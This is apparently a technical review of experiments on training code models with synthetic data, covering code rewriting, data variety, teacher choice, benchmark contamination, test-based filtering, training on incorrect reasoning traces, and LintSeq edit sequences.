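| Half raw, half CodeEnhance | 100 billion | 26.8 | 49.5 |
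| Mixture | 100 billion | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| Mixture with 20% raw code | 100 billion | 36.6 | 45.0 |
| Raw code | 600 billion | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| CodeEnhance | 600 billion | 32.3 | 3.4 |
| Mixture | 600 billion | 40.2 | 33.9 |

The runs with 100 billion tokens are the fairer test of rewriting because, in the longer runs, the model trained on the raw code and the CodeEnhance files five times but on the mixture only once. The extra passes lowered CodeEnhance's HumanEval+ score, while new material raised the mixture's. Even the shorter runs aren't an equal comparison. The model had already trained on code, so it may have had less to learn from the raw files, and the token count excludes the computation needed to generate the synthetic data.

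Gupta and colleagues also attribute the collapse on MBPP to function names. For example, a test might call `is_Power_Of_Two` when the model has named the function `is_power_of_two`. Naming may not be the whole explanation, because the CodeEnhance model also did worse than the raw-code model in all five other languages in the comparison. In Java, it scored 3.7%, compared with 20.7% for the raw-code model.

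The mixture's weakness on MBPP+ disappeared after fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the two 600-billion-token models, one trained on raw code and one on the mixture, on the same 5 million Python tasks. The mixture model then led by 78.7% to 70.7% on HumanEval+, by 53.4% to 49.2% on MBPP+ and by 26.1% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench. Its earlier MBPP+ score seems to reflect habits that training can change, not a lack of ability.

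On DevEval, the researchers' own test of developer tasks, the mixture model won 8.1% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the raw-code model won none. This result warrants more caution because gpt-oss-20b generated most of the training data, wrote the test questions and judged the answers. Gupta and colleagues report that rankings stayed the same when Claude was the judge, but the test still closely resembles the training data.

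### The effect of variety on the student

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested variety more directly. Their method, PriCoder, picks one to five library functions for each request and favors those that few examples have used. A function that appears in c accepted examples gets a weight of

1 / (c + 1)^0.7

so a function with 99 examples has about one twenty-fifth of the weight of an unused one. The method then has the model combine two or three existing examples into a larger one. A filter removes examples that fail generated tests or that an AI judge rejects. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote its own training data. All four datasets were the same size.

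| Training data | Functions per example | Functions covered | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.4 | 35.4 |
| Direct prompting | 2.3 | 72 | 33.0 | 41.0 |
| Direct prompting, filtered | 2.0 | 179 | 44.9 | 57.7 |
| PriCoder, unfiltered | 4.0 | 179 | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| PriCoder, filtered | 3.7 | 179 | 48.0 | 62.8 |

Without a filter, the more varied data raised pass@1 by almost 11 points over direct prompting. Filtered direct prompting did about as well as the unfiltered varied data, but it also covered all 179 functions, so we can't attribute its gain to the filter alone. When both datasets were filtered and covered all the functions, using more functions per example added another 3 points.

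Variety may not be the only reason for that last gain. The test problems need an average of 4.6 library functions each, so PriCoder's examples were also more similar to the test problems.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked with text rather than code. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents and to complete short stories. For each task, they generated seven datasets of equal size but different variety. They made the questions less varied by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and the stories less varied by giving the generator fewer topics.

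In the main experiment, greater variety lowered the loss on human-written test examples, but models trained on human data always did better, even when the generated stories were more varied than the human ones. The generated stories also differed from human stories in length and content, increasingly so as variety rose. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human data was 2.45 for the least varied set and 3.02 for the most varied. For the questions, the divergence stayed at about 0.01 or less.

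The amount of human data mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced part of a human dataset with generated examples, loss rose even when the generated share was only 10%. Adding generated examples to a set of only about 2,200 human question-and-answer examples improved results, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once generated data reached about 80%. Adding generated stories made results worse. Variety generally helped, but in a follow-up with different dataset sizes, the smallest model did worse on questions as variety increased.

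Loss on human text measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. A program can be correct without looking like human code, so the study is better evidence about drift than about correctness. The study suggests that developers who add variety should also check that the data still resembles the intended task.

### What embedding similarity can miss

Sun and colleagues used embeddings to compare the variety of three synthetic datasets. They took 1,000 examples from each and calculated the average similarity between pairs. CodeEvo's problems were the least alike. When they included the solutions, CodeEvo was about as varied as OSS-Instruct, which draws on human code for every example.

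However, an average over random pairs can hide repetition. In one of CodeEvo's starting problems, the program must check whether a six-character string is the name of a past contest on the programming site AtCoder. The first new version repeats the problem almost word for word and adds a check for invalid input. The second requires the program to print "Special Case" if the contest number is a multiple of 7. The third returns to little more than the original problem with an error message.

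Such copies barely affect the average similarity between pairs of examples. If 5,000 starting problems each produced the same number of examples, only about one random pair in 5,000 would share a starting problem. If pairs from different starting problems had a similarity of 0.3 and pairs from the same one were identical, with a similarity of 1, the average would rise from 0.3 to only about 0.3001. Comparing each example with its nearest neighbor would reveal the repetition much better.

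Embeddings can also separate problems that have different stories but need the same algorithm. Sun and colleagues measured variety only in the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained models wrote more varied code.

### Weaker and stronger teachers

In the CodeEvo experiments, Sun and colleagues compared teachers directly by generating one set of data with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and another with gpt-oss-120B. They did this with both CodeEvo and Evol-Instruct, kept the number of examples equal for each method, and trained two students. The larger teacher produced the better student in 33 of the 36 comparisons across nine benchmark scores.

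With CodeEvo data, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% on LiveCodeBench with the larger teacher and 39.8% with the smaller ones. The only exceptions were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's results on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming with many libraries. On the code-completion version of the benchmark's hard subset, that model scored 22.9% with the larger teacher and 26.4% with the smaller ones. Each result comes from a single run. The larger teacher is also newer and comes from another company, so its size may not explain why it did better.

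Gupta and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the model that rewrites Python files. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens from each rewriting model.

| Rewriting model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (better-quality raw code) | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 30.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 33.5 | 52.1 |
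| gpt-oss-20b | 31.7 | 5.0 |

They conclude that smaller models preserve useful variation in style. Most of the evidence is in the MBPP+ column, where naming has a large effect. On HumanEval+, the 4-billion-parameter rewriter beat gpt-oss-20b by only three problems. That difference could easily be due to chance, since training on just the higher-quality half of the gpt-oss-20b data gave 34.8% and training on just the lower-quality half gave 33.5%, both better than the 31.7% from the full set.

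The smallest rewriter provides the best evidence on whether rewriting needs a stronger teacher. It had a third of the student's parameters, yet training on its rewritten code gave better results than training on raw code on both tests, with six more problems solved on HumanEval+. The improvement is small, and the rewriter had instruction training that the student lacked, so the student may still have learned from a model more capable in some respects. SwallowCode's gain was larger, at 14 points, which suggests that much of the benefit of rewriting may depend on how capable the teacher is.

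AI judges poorly predicted which data would produce the better student. When gpt-oss-120b compared rewritten files with files from a rival Nvidia dataset, it preferred those rewritten by gpt-oss-20b 94% of the time and those rewritten by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 44% of the time. Yet the students trained on the two rewritten sets scored about the same on HumanEval+, and the one trained on the Gemma rewrites scored far higher on MBPP+.

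### Other model families and several teachers

Data from one model family can train another. In the PriCoder experiments, Llama-3.1-8B reached a pass@5 of 50.6% on the library tasks after training on its own examples and 53.9% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The same Qwen data also helped Qwen models smaller and larger than the teacher, raising pass@1 from 15.9% to 41.7% for one with 3 billion parameters and from 24.6% to 53.2% for one with 14 billion.

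The teacher didn't have to be a better programmer than the 14-billion-parameter student, because the useful knowledge came from the library's documentation, which the teacher could read while it wrote the examples. The result may not carry over to ordinary programming problems, where the teacher has no such outside source of information.

There is less evidence on combining teachers. Gupta and colleagues trained their student on a blend of three rewritten datasets, CodeEnhance, SwallowCode and Nvidia's, each from a different rewriting model. The student scored 41.5% on HumanEval+ and 13.8% on MBPP+, compared with 42.1% and 46.6% when trained on Nvidia's data alone. A blend of Gemma's rewritten files, CodeQA problems and 5% raw code scored higher, at 43.3% and 53.4%. But this blend added a new type of data along with a second teacher, and CodeQA problems are written in the format of benchmark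 problems. A clean test would keep the prompts and source files fixed and change only the number of teachers.

### Benchmark problems in synthetic data

A synthetic dataset can raise benchmark scores by including the benchmark's own problems. The code snippet in a request to the teacher may come from a copy of the benchmark, or the teacher may paraphrase a problem it has memorized. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the 164 HumanEval problems and found every one at least 43 times.

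They also found many problems in an Evol-Instruct dataset that were equivalent to HumanEval problems. To see how this overlap affects scores, they wrote a benchmark, LBPP, with 161 Python problems that their annotators could not easily find online. Adding the Evol-Instruct data to the training of one of Cohere's Command R models raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2% but did not change its LBPP score.

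Copying is one possible explanation, but Matton and colleagues point out that short, self-contained programming problems are limited in number, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them by accident. LBPP is also harder than HumanEval, so an improvement on easy problems might not show up there. In either case, the HumanEval gain overstates how much the model improved at programming in general.

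Filters that look for matching text miss many of these overlaps, because edits such as renaming a variable change a program's text but not what it does. Nearly identical requests can also describe different tasks. Matton and colleagues give an example of two requests that differ in one word, where one asks whether a string is a decimal number and the other asks whether it is a verb.

Later projects have checked their synthetic data in several ways and reported little overlap:

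- *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) compared the code in 1,364 test tasks with the most similar code in its training data.
- *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) searched for shared word sequences and needed to remove very little.
- *ExecVerify* (2026) compared embeddings and removed nothing, because no example exceeded its similarity limit of 0.95.

These checks help find close copies, but a limit of 0.95 could still let through a problem that a teacher has reworded thoroughly. A low similarity score also doesn't show how much the remaining overlap affects results. Matton and colleagues compared gains on familiar and new problems, which gives more direct evidence.

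CodeAlchemy does fairly well by this standard. After fine-tuning, its mixture model scored 6.3 points higher than the raw-code model on LiveCodeBench and 8 points higher on HumanEval+. But the LiveCodeBench problems dated from May 2023 to January 2025, and the teacher, gpt-oss-20b, may have seen some of them because OpenAI released it in August 2025. With synthetic data, test problems have to be newer than the teacher's training data as well as the student's.

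Contamination is also a concern for CodeEvo, whose largest dataset raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 17.1% to 28.1%. Sun and colleagues report that a similarity check found no contamination, but their starting problems came partly from the kind of contest sites that LiveCodeBench uses. The AtCoder problem about past contests dates from April 2024, within the benchmark's range of May 2023 to April 2025.

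## Experiments on filtering synthetic programs with tests

A newly generated programming problem has no human-written tests, so developers usually have a teacher model write tests along with the problem and one or more solutions. They then run each solution and train only on the solutions that pass. For example, *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) keeps a solution from the synthetic dataset OpenCodeInstruct only if it passes every test and gets high scores from an AI judge. This leaves about 500,000 examples.

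*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, expresses the rule as a formula. If V(s) is the share of its tests that solution s passes, the solution enters the training set when

V(s) ≥ τ

where τ is the pass threshold. Developers usually set τ to 1, so a single failed test excludes a solution. Gureja and colleagues use the term "verification ceiling" for the limit that the tests set on the data. However good the teacher is, correct programs that fail the tests never reach the student, and wrong programs that pass them do.

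Both errors can happen on the same problem. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, taking the average of the two middle values when the length is even. A model might write these tests (an invented example):

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
```

The last answer should be 2.5, so a correct program fails and the filter discards it. The filter keeps a program that returns `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`, which passes both tests but doesn't apply the rule for even lengths.

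### Errors in generated tests

*Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (2026) notes that reliable expected outputs are often harder to obtain than inputs. A common remedy is to run many candidate programs on the same input and treat the most frequent output as correct. This fails when most candidates make the same mistake.

Inputs can also be too easy. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In CodeContests, another collection of contest problems, 46% of the programs that pass give correct answers but are too slow for the human-written tests. In one of its example problems, a program must compute the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are usually shallow, but too slow on a large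 tree that forms a single long chain.

He and colleagues had a model write programs that generate such difficult inputs, then ran up to eight human solutions to get the expected outputs. They accepted the outputs when two human programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The share of passing programs that were correct was about 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests. But the method needs human solutions, which don't exist for newly invented problems. *rStar-Coder* (2025) acknowledges that some of these problems may not even be solvable.

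Extra tests can make a filter worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) tried additional generated tests on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. On two of the problems it discusses, the new tests rejected many correct programs without catching more incorrect ones.

### Richer tests and more tests

Gureja and colleagues measured how such filters affect a student model, Cohere's Command 7B base model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests unless an experiment required other models. Most training sets combined 70,000 synthetic examples with 70,000 public examples of contest-style code and a small share of other material. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds and averaged the results over six benchmarks, which contain about 3,900 problems in Python, C++, Java and JavaScript.

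This is not a self-filter, but if DeepSeek-V3 misunderstands a problem, the same misunderstanding can affect both the solution and the tests.

The researchers compared three ways of prompting for tests:

- Minimal: the model sees only the problem and writes at least three tests.
- Structured: the model also sees a solution and the minimal tests, and writes about eight tests that cover more edge cases.
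- Contrastive: the model sees several candidate solutions and writes tests intended to make some of them fail.

With τ set to 1 and equal amounts of data, structured tests gave an average pass@1 about 3 points higher than minimal tests. Contrastive tests added another point, bringing the average to 7 points above the base model's. The 3-point difference amounts to more than 100 benchmark problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the extra point from contrastive tests is less certain.

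The richer sets also contained more tests, but a separate experiment suggests that the number of tests alone doesn't explain the gain. Gureja and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and required solutions to pass one, two, three or four tests. Requiring two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. Structured tests may also have an advantage that the study did not examine. A model given a solution can write expected outputs that match it, which would keep some correct programs from being rejected but also hide some bugs.

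Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, but lowered them by 1 in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript.

### Why strict filters remove hard problems

To find out why more tests hurt, Gureja and colleagues had another model, Command A, rate the difficulty of the problems that remained after each filter. The more tests a solution had to pass, the smaller the share of hard problems.

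Some of this loss is unavoidable, because teachers solve fewer hard problems. But models also make more mistakes when they write tests for hard problems, and those mistakes remove correct solutions. Suppose 10% of the tests for hard problems and 2% of those for easy ones are wrong, each wrong test rejects a correct solution, and the errors are independent. A correct solution then passes n tests with probability 0.9^n for a hard problem and 0.98^n for an easy one. The table starts with equal numbers of correct solutions to hard and easy problems.

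| Tests required | Hard solutions kept | Easy solutions kept | Easy share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| 2 | 81% | 96% | 54% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% | 58% |
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 66% |

The teacher's own failures also skew the filtered data toward easy problems. If the teacher solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, even perfect tests turn an equal mix of the two into one that is 69% easy. Four imperfect tests raise that share to 76%. In the reweighting formula, the acceptance rate r therefore depends on difficulty as well as correctness.

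Gureja and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the training problems directly. They compared two training sets, each with 40% medium problems. The harder set had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the easier set had the reverse. Average pass@1 was 6 points higher with the harder set, twice the gain from structured tests. Both sets used a threshold of 0.6, so many solutions may have failed some tests. The experiment shows that difficulty matters a great deal under a loose filter, but it doesn't directly compare loosely checked hard problems with strictly checked easy ones.

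Filters that rely on agreement among programs can have the same bias. *CodeScaler* (2026) notes that rStar-Coder's verification procedure often discards challenging tests because they are unlikely to pass its agreement check. *QueST* (2025) instead treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign that a problem is hard, and trains a generator to write more problems like it. Fine-tuning on the resulting data gave better scores than earlier methods with fewer examples, especially on hard problems. Disagreement can also mean that a problem is badly worded, so the method may select some of those too.

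### Lower pass thresholds and AI judges

Lowering the threshold can recover correct solutions that fail because of a wrong test. In the worked example with four tests, accepting programs that pass at least three keeps 95% of the hard solutions and almost all of the easy ones, so the easy share of accepted solutions falls from 58% to 51%. However, the lower threshold also accepts programs with a real bug if they fail only one test.

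Gureja and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.1 to 1, always with 70,000 synthetic examples. Thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the best results in most languages. Whether a lower threshold helped also depended on the type of test. On LBPP, the benchmark from Matton and colleagues, lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised pass@1 by about 1 point with structured tests and by less with contrastive ones, but lowered it by half a point with minimal tests.

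According to the researchers, this happens because weak tests let too many bad programs through once the threshold drops. That is plausible, but the differences are small. LBPP has 633 problems across the four languages, so half a percentage point is about three problems. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 also has no effect when there are exactly three tests, because a program that passes two of them scores only 0.67.

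The researchers also tried replacing the tests with AI judges. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each chose one solution per problem that they considered correct, without running any code. Training on their choices worked about as well as using structured tests and better than using minimal tests. The two judges' selections overlapped by only 49%, and each overlapped by about a third with the solutions selected by structured tests. Training on largely different sets of programs can therefore produce student models with similar scores.

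### A human audit of generated tests

Gureja and colleagues asked programmers to examine the minimal tests for 300 Python examples, 200 that had passed and 100 that had failed. Junior experts judged the tests and wrote more of their own, and senior experts then reviewed and extended this work. Only 21% of the generated test sets were correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, and the remaining quarter or so contained mistakes.

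Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. The filter may therefore have discarded many usable programs, although passing an expert's tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

The generated and expert tests agreed on which solutions were good only slightly more often than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 between generated and expert tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior experts' tests. Counting only the generated tests that experts had judged correct raised the first figure to just 0.09.

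Wrong expected outputs therefore can't explain all of the disagreement. Missing edge cases explain some of it, and vague problem descriptions may explain more, since two people can reasonably expect different behavior when a function receives invalid input. The audit covered only minimal tests in Python, so the richer tests may be more reliable.

### Correct, incorrect and human-written solutions

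Gureja and colleagues tested whether correctness matters much, given that looser filters can help. They collected about 41,000 problems, each with one solution labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the "incorrect" ones passed 5%. Training on the correct solutions gave a pass@1 score 3 points higher than training on the incorrect ones.

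Because the problems were the same, difficulty can't explain the gap. The result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' one-round experiment on APPS. Still, 3 points is a modest gain for such a large difference in the data. The public examples may have reduced the effect by giving both students good code. The comparison also leaves out problems the teacher couldn't solve, where filtering changes the mix most.

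The same study trained students on either human-written or synthetic solutions to the same problems, and their scores were within 1 point of each other. Using the same problems makes this a fairer test of human code than Wei and colleagues' experiment. Who wrote the solutions seems to matter little for correctness on these benchmarks. The study did not measure whether the students trained on human code wrote more varied programs or ones closer to human style.

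Training on more solutions per problem also helped. Gureja and colleagues trained student models on one, two or five solutions to each problem, drawn from several teacher models at various temperatures. Using two or five solutions raised average pass@1 compared with using one, even though the solutions passed only about half their tests on average. The researchers attribute the gain to diversity, but the additional solutions may also have enlarged the training set.

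### OpenThoughts and filters that did not help

Gureja and colleagues designed their study partly in response to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which found no benefit from filtering with generated tests. Guha and colleagues started with 45,000 questions and answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each answer that contained Python. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 examples from the filtered data and another on 16,000 chosen at random.

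| Training data | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed generated tests | 36.0 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Random | 38.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |

The filter was weak by Cohere's standards, and it left answers without Python untouched. That could explain why filtering didn't help, but not why the filtered data did worse. The filter may have removed hard problems, which could explain the worse result, but Guha and colleagues don't report the difficulty of the two sets.

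The researchers also compared other ways of selecting answers. They generated 63,200 answers to coding questions, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. The scores are averages over three code benchmarks, with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.6.

| Answers used | Code average |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 27.4 |
| Contain Python code | 27.8 |
| Resemble DeepSeek-R1's answers to contest problems | 27.2 |
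| Agree with the most common solution | 26.6 |
| Judged correct by a GPT model | 25.5 |
| Random half | 25.1 |

Guha and colleagues decided not to filter, because no method clearly beat keeping every answer. That is reasonable for a developer who has already generated the answers, but the full set was twice as large as the filtered sets. At equal size, selecting answers that agreed with the majority beat random selection by 1.5 points, so filtering did seem to improve the average example.

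The effect may also depend on the student model. Verification for an earlier version of the dataset used unit tests for code and answer matching for mathematics. It lowered the code average from 24.2 to 21.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model but raised it from 43.8 to 45.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Choosing hard questions did not reproduce Cohere's 6-point gain. When Guha and colleagues kept the coding questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, the average code score was 27.7, compared with 28.6 for a random selection. The method did improve mathematics and science scores. Their coding questions came from programming contests and a forum for code puzzles, so even a random selection may have been hard enough.

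### Wrong answers in long reasoning traces

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) tested filtering on examples that contain both a program and a reasoning trace, the long text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote several examples for each contest problem. The problems came with tests, some derived from known correct solutions, so the filter did not rely on a model to guess the expected outputs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of these examples.

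| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The set of all solutions was almost three times as large as the others, which could explain why it beat the set of correct solutions. Size can't explain why incorrect solutions beat correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. The result therefore shows that examples from hard problems can be more useful than correct examples from easier ones, at least when they include long reasoning, but it doesn't show that the errors themselves help.

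*Hint Tuning* (2026) describes a similar side effect. Training on 1,000 unfiltered traces produced a better model than training on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. The filter had mainly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems, which reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, so again the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness.

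*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced design, though it tested mathematics rather than code. Qwen3-4B answered each of 3,000 problems 16 times, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Student models trained only on the incorrect traces were 97.7% as accurate at mathematics as those trained on the correct ones.

Students trained on wrong answers even got better at the problems in their own training set. One 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 13% to 34.6%, so it evidently had not just memorized the wrong answers. Training on correct traces brought it to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to break a problem into steps and keep a long argument going. A single arithmetic mistake can make the answer wrong even when most of the steps are right.

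The student models also improved at programming. With the standard training loss, LiveCodeBench scores after training on correct and incorrect traces differed by only 0.2 to 1.4 points, and three of the four students scored higher with correct traces. But none of the students had trained on incorrect programs, so the result shows that flawed mathematical reasoning can help with code, not that flawed code is harmless. Both sets of traces drew on the same pool of problems, but the incorrect set presumably contained more traces from the hardest problems.

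Other results on traces are mixed. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that students trained on unfiltered data did better on mathematics and code than those trained only on traces with correct answers. It also cites work by Lippmann and Yang in which training on traces with wrong answers improved the original model, but training on correct ones helped more.

### Differences between the experiments

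The results conflict less once the design of each comparison is taken into account.

| Comparison | Material | Same problems on both sides | Equal size | Effect of correct or filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | Programs | Yes | Yes | 3 points better |
| Guha and colleagues, generated tests | Reasoning and code | No | Yes | 2.5 points worse on LiveCodeBench |
| Ahmad and colleagues, correct or incorrect | Reasoning and code | No | Yes | 5.3 points worse on LiveCodeBench |
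| Yu and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning | Same pool, different proportions | Nearly | Slightly better |

Models trained on correct solutions did better when the problems were identical, but worse when filtering could change which problems were included. This supports Cohere's explanation that filters do harm mainly by removing hard problems. However, filtering also changes the material, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

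A wrong final program could do less harm when it follows a long reasoning trace, because ordinary fine-tuning trains the student on every token. The traces in one sample of OpenThoughts data averaged about 11,600 tokens, so a 300-token program would be less than 3% of such an example. In Cohere's data, by contrast, the program is most of what the student learns to write. Much of the benefit of traces evidently comes from the reasoning itself, since the average score over four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3 when Guha and colleagues removed the parts in which the model reconsidered its work.

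None of these studies trained students on equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces for the same programming problems. That experiment would separate the value of correct code from the value of difficult problems.

### Using wrong programs as contrast

A student can also learn from a wrong program without imitating it. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reused the attempts a teacher had made during its own reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The teacher had tried each problem at least 16 times, and the system had recorded which attempts succeeded.

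The student first imitated correct answers to problems that the teacher had always solved. It then trained on problems that the teacher had sometimes failed, using direct preference optimization, which makes a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect answer to the same problem. Across mathematics and Python tasks, the students did about as well on average as students trained in the usual way on newly generated correct answers.

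The order of training mattered for weaker students. Preference training alone improved strong students, but weaker ones collapsed. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the correct answers were too unlike what those students would write, and that training them first to imitate answers to easy problems narrows the gap. Each pair contrasts a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, so the method can use incorrect answers to hard problems without teaching the student to reproduce them. It still needs at least one correct answer per problem, so it also excludes problems that the teacher never solved.

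## Experiments that train on synthetic edits instead of human commits

The experiments so far have mostly trained models to write whole programs. Commits in public repositories provide a huge supply of human examples for teaching a model to change existing code. CommitPack, a collection of GitHub commits that each change a single file, takes up 4 terabytes, but CommitPackFT, the subset released for fine-tuning, is only about 2 gigabytes. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three common problems with commits: terse messages, unrelated changes saved together, and automatic commits by simple bots.

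### What commits leave out

A developer can turn a commit into a training example by using the message as the instruction and the change as the answer. Most messages are too vague for this. Even in CommitPackFT, Zi and colleagues found a median message length of 43 characters and a median change of four lines. According to *Can It Edit?* (2023), the main filter behind that dataset kept commits whose messages begin with an imperative verb, as instructions usually do. A message like "Fix bug" would pass, but a model can't learn from it which behavior was wrong.

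Unrelated changes within a commit are a particular problem for next-edit prediction, because the earlier changes then don't help predict the next one. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) started with 154,019 commits from CommitPackFT. Fixed rules, such as requiring at least two separate changes per commit and no deletions, left 3,955. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the last change in each commit followed logically from the earlier ones, and rejected 19%. One unsuitable example raised a version number and also changed the author's contact details. The rules also removed many good commits, so these figures don't show how many commits are badly made.

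Commits also don't record the order in which a programmer made the changes. A diff lists them from the top of a file to the bottom. Lu and colleagues treat this as chronological order, but the programmer may have worked in a different one.

A set of 3,211 carefully chosen commits was enough to train a useful model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on these commits, exactly reproduced the programmer's next change in 51.4% of 210 test cases, compared with 46.7% for the best commercial models tested. Its lead seems to come from making only one change at a time, because when extra changes didn't count as errors, it scored 52.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 68.6%.

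### LintSeq on a four-line program

LintSeq, the 2024 algorithm from Piterbarg and colleagues, supplies the missing steps by rule. Take this invented program:

```python
import math
def circumference(r):
    r = abs(r)
    return 2 * math.pi * r
```

1. LintSeq picks a random line to delete, here `r = abs(r)`. The linter finds no new error, so the other three lines stay.
2. It picks `import math` next. The `return` line now uses a name that doesn't exist, so LintSeq deletes that line too. This leaves a function without a body, which is a syntax error, so the `def` line also goes and the file is empty.

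Reversing the deletions gives two insertions. The first creates a program that works for positive numbers:

```diff
+import math
+def circumference(r):
+    return 2 * math.pi * r
```

The second handles negative ones:

```diff
 import math
 def circumference(r):
+    r = abs(r)
     return 2 * math.pi * r
```

If LintSeq had picked the `return` line first, the sequence would have had three edits instead of two. Piterbarg and colleagues generated five sequences for each program in their dataset. The programs had 14 lines on average, and the sequences had about four edits. A model trained on this data writes a series of insertions, and a script applies them one by one to an empty file.

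OpenAI models wrote about 38,000 of the underlying programs, and StarCoder2-15B wrote about 51,000. The steps are in random order, so a sequence may not resemble how a person would write the program.

### Scores on one attempt and on many

Piterbarg and colleagues first tested the method on TinyCodeLM, two small models they had pretrained on web text and Python. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on whole programs and another on edit sequences made from the same programs. The table gives scores in percent, with standard errors.

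| Model and training format | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, whole programs | 9.1 ± 2.3 | 13.5 ± 0.6 | 11.5 ± 1.9 | 21.6 ± 0.4 |
| 150 million parameters, edits | 12.8 ± 2.6 | 20.6 ± 1.1 | 13.6 ± 2.1 | 24.4 ± 0.8 |
| 400 million parameters, whole programs | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 18.5 ± 1.1 | 15.5 ± 2.1 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |
| 400 million parameters, edits | 13.4 ± 2.0 | 20.9 ± 1.1 | 19.4 ± 2.4 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |

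The smaller model gained 3.7 points in HumanEval pass@1, which the paper describes as a 41% improvement. This gain amounts to six problems out of 164 and could easily be chance. The 7.1-point gain in pass@10 is much larger than its standard errors, so it is better evidence that the edit format helped.

The same pattern appears in four larger models from other developers. Each cell gives the score after training on whole programs, then the score after training on edits.

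| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@50 | CodeContests pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion parameters | 15.3 → 22.0 | 41.7 → 55.5 | 2.3 → 7.0 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | 35.2 → 38.4 | 62.2 → 87.3 | 18.6 → 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.4 → 38.5 | 64.2 → 82.7 | 12.8 → 21.8 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 50.2 → 49.7 | 81.4 → 89.6 | 19.5 → 23.1 |

Llama is the most informative case because its pass@1 on HumanEval hardly changed while its pass@50 rose by 18.5 points. Greater reliability would have raised both, so the model's successes seem to have spread over more problems. This is still indirect evidence of variety, but it is better evidence than a general rise in scores would be.

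Two choices in the experiment make the comparison harder to interpret. Piterbarg and colleagues report the best score for each k across several sampling settings, so a model's pass@1 and pass@50 may come from different settings. They also tested the larger models on HumanEval only at temperatures of 1.0 to 1.2, and a model trained on whole programs might do better at a lower temperature.

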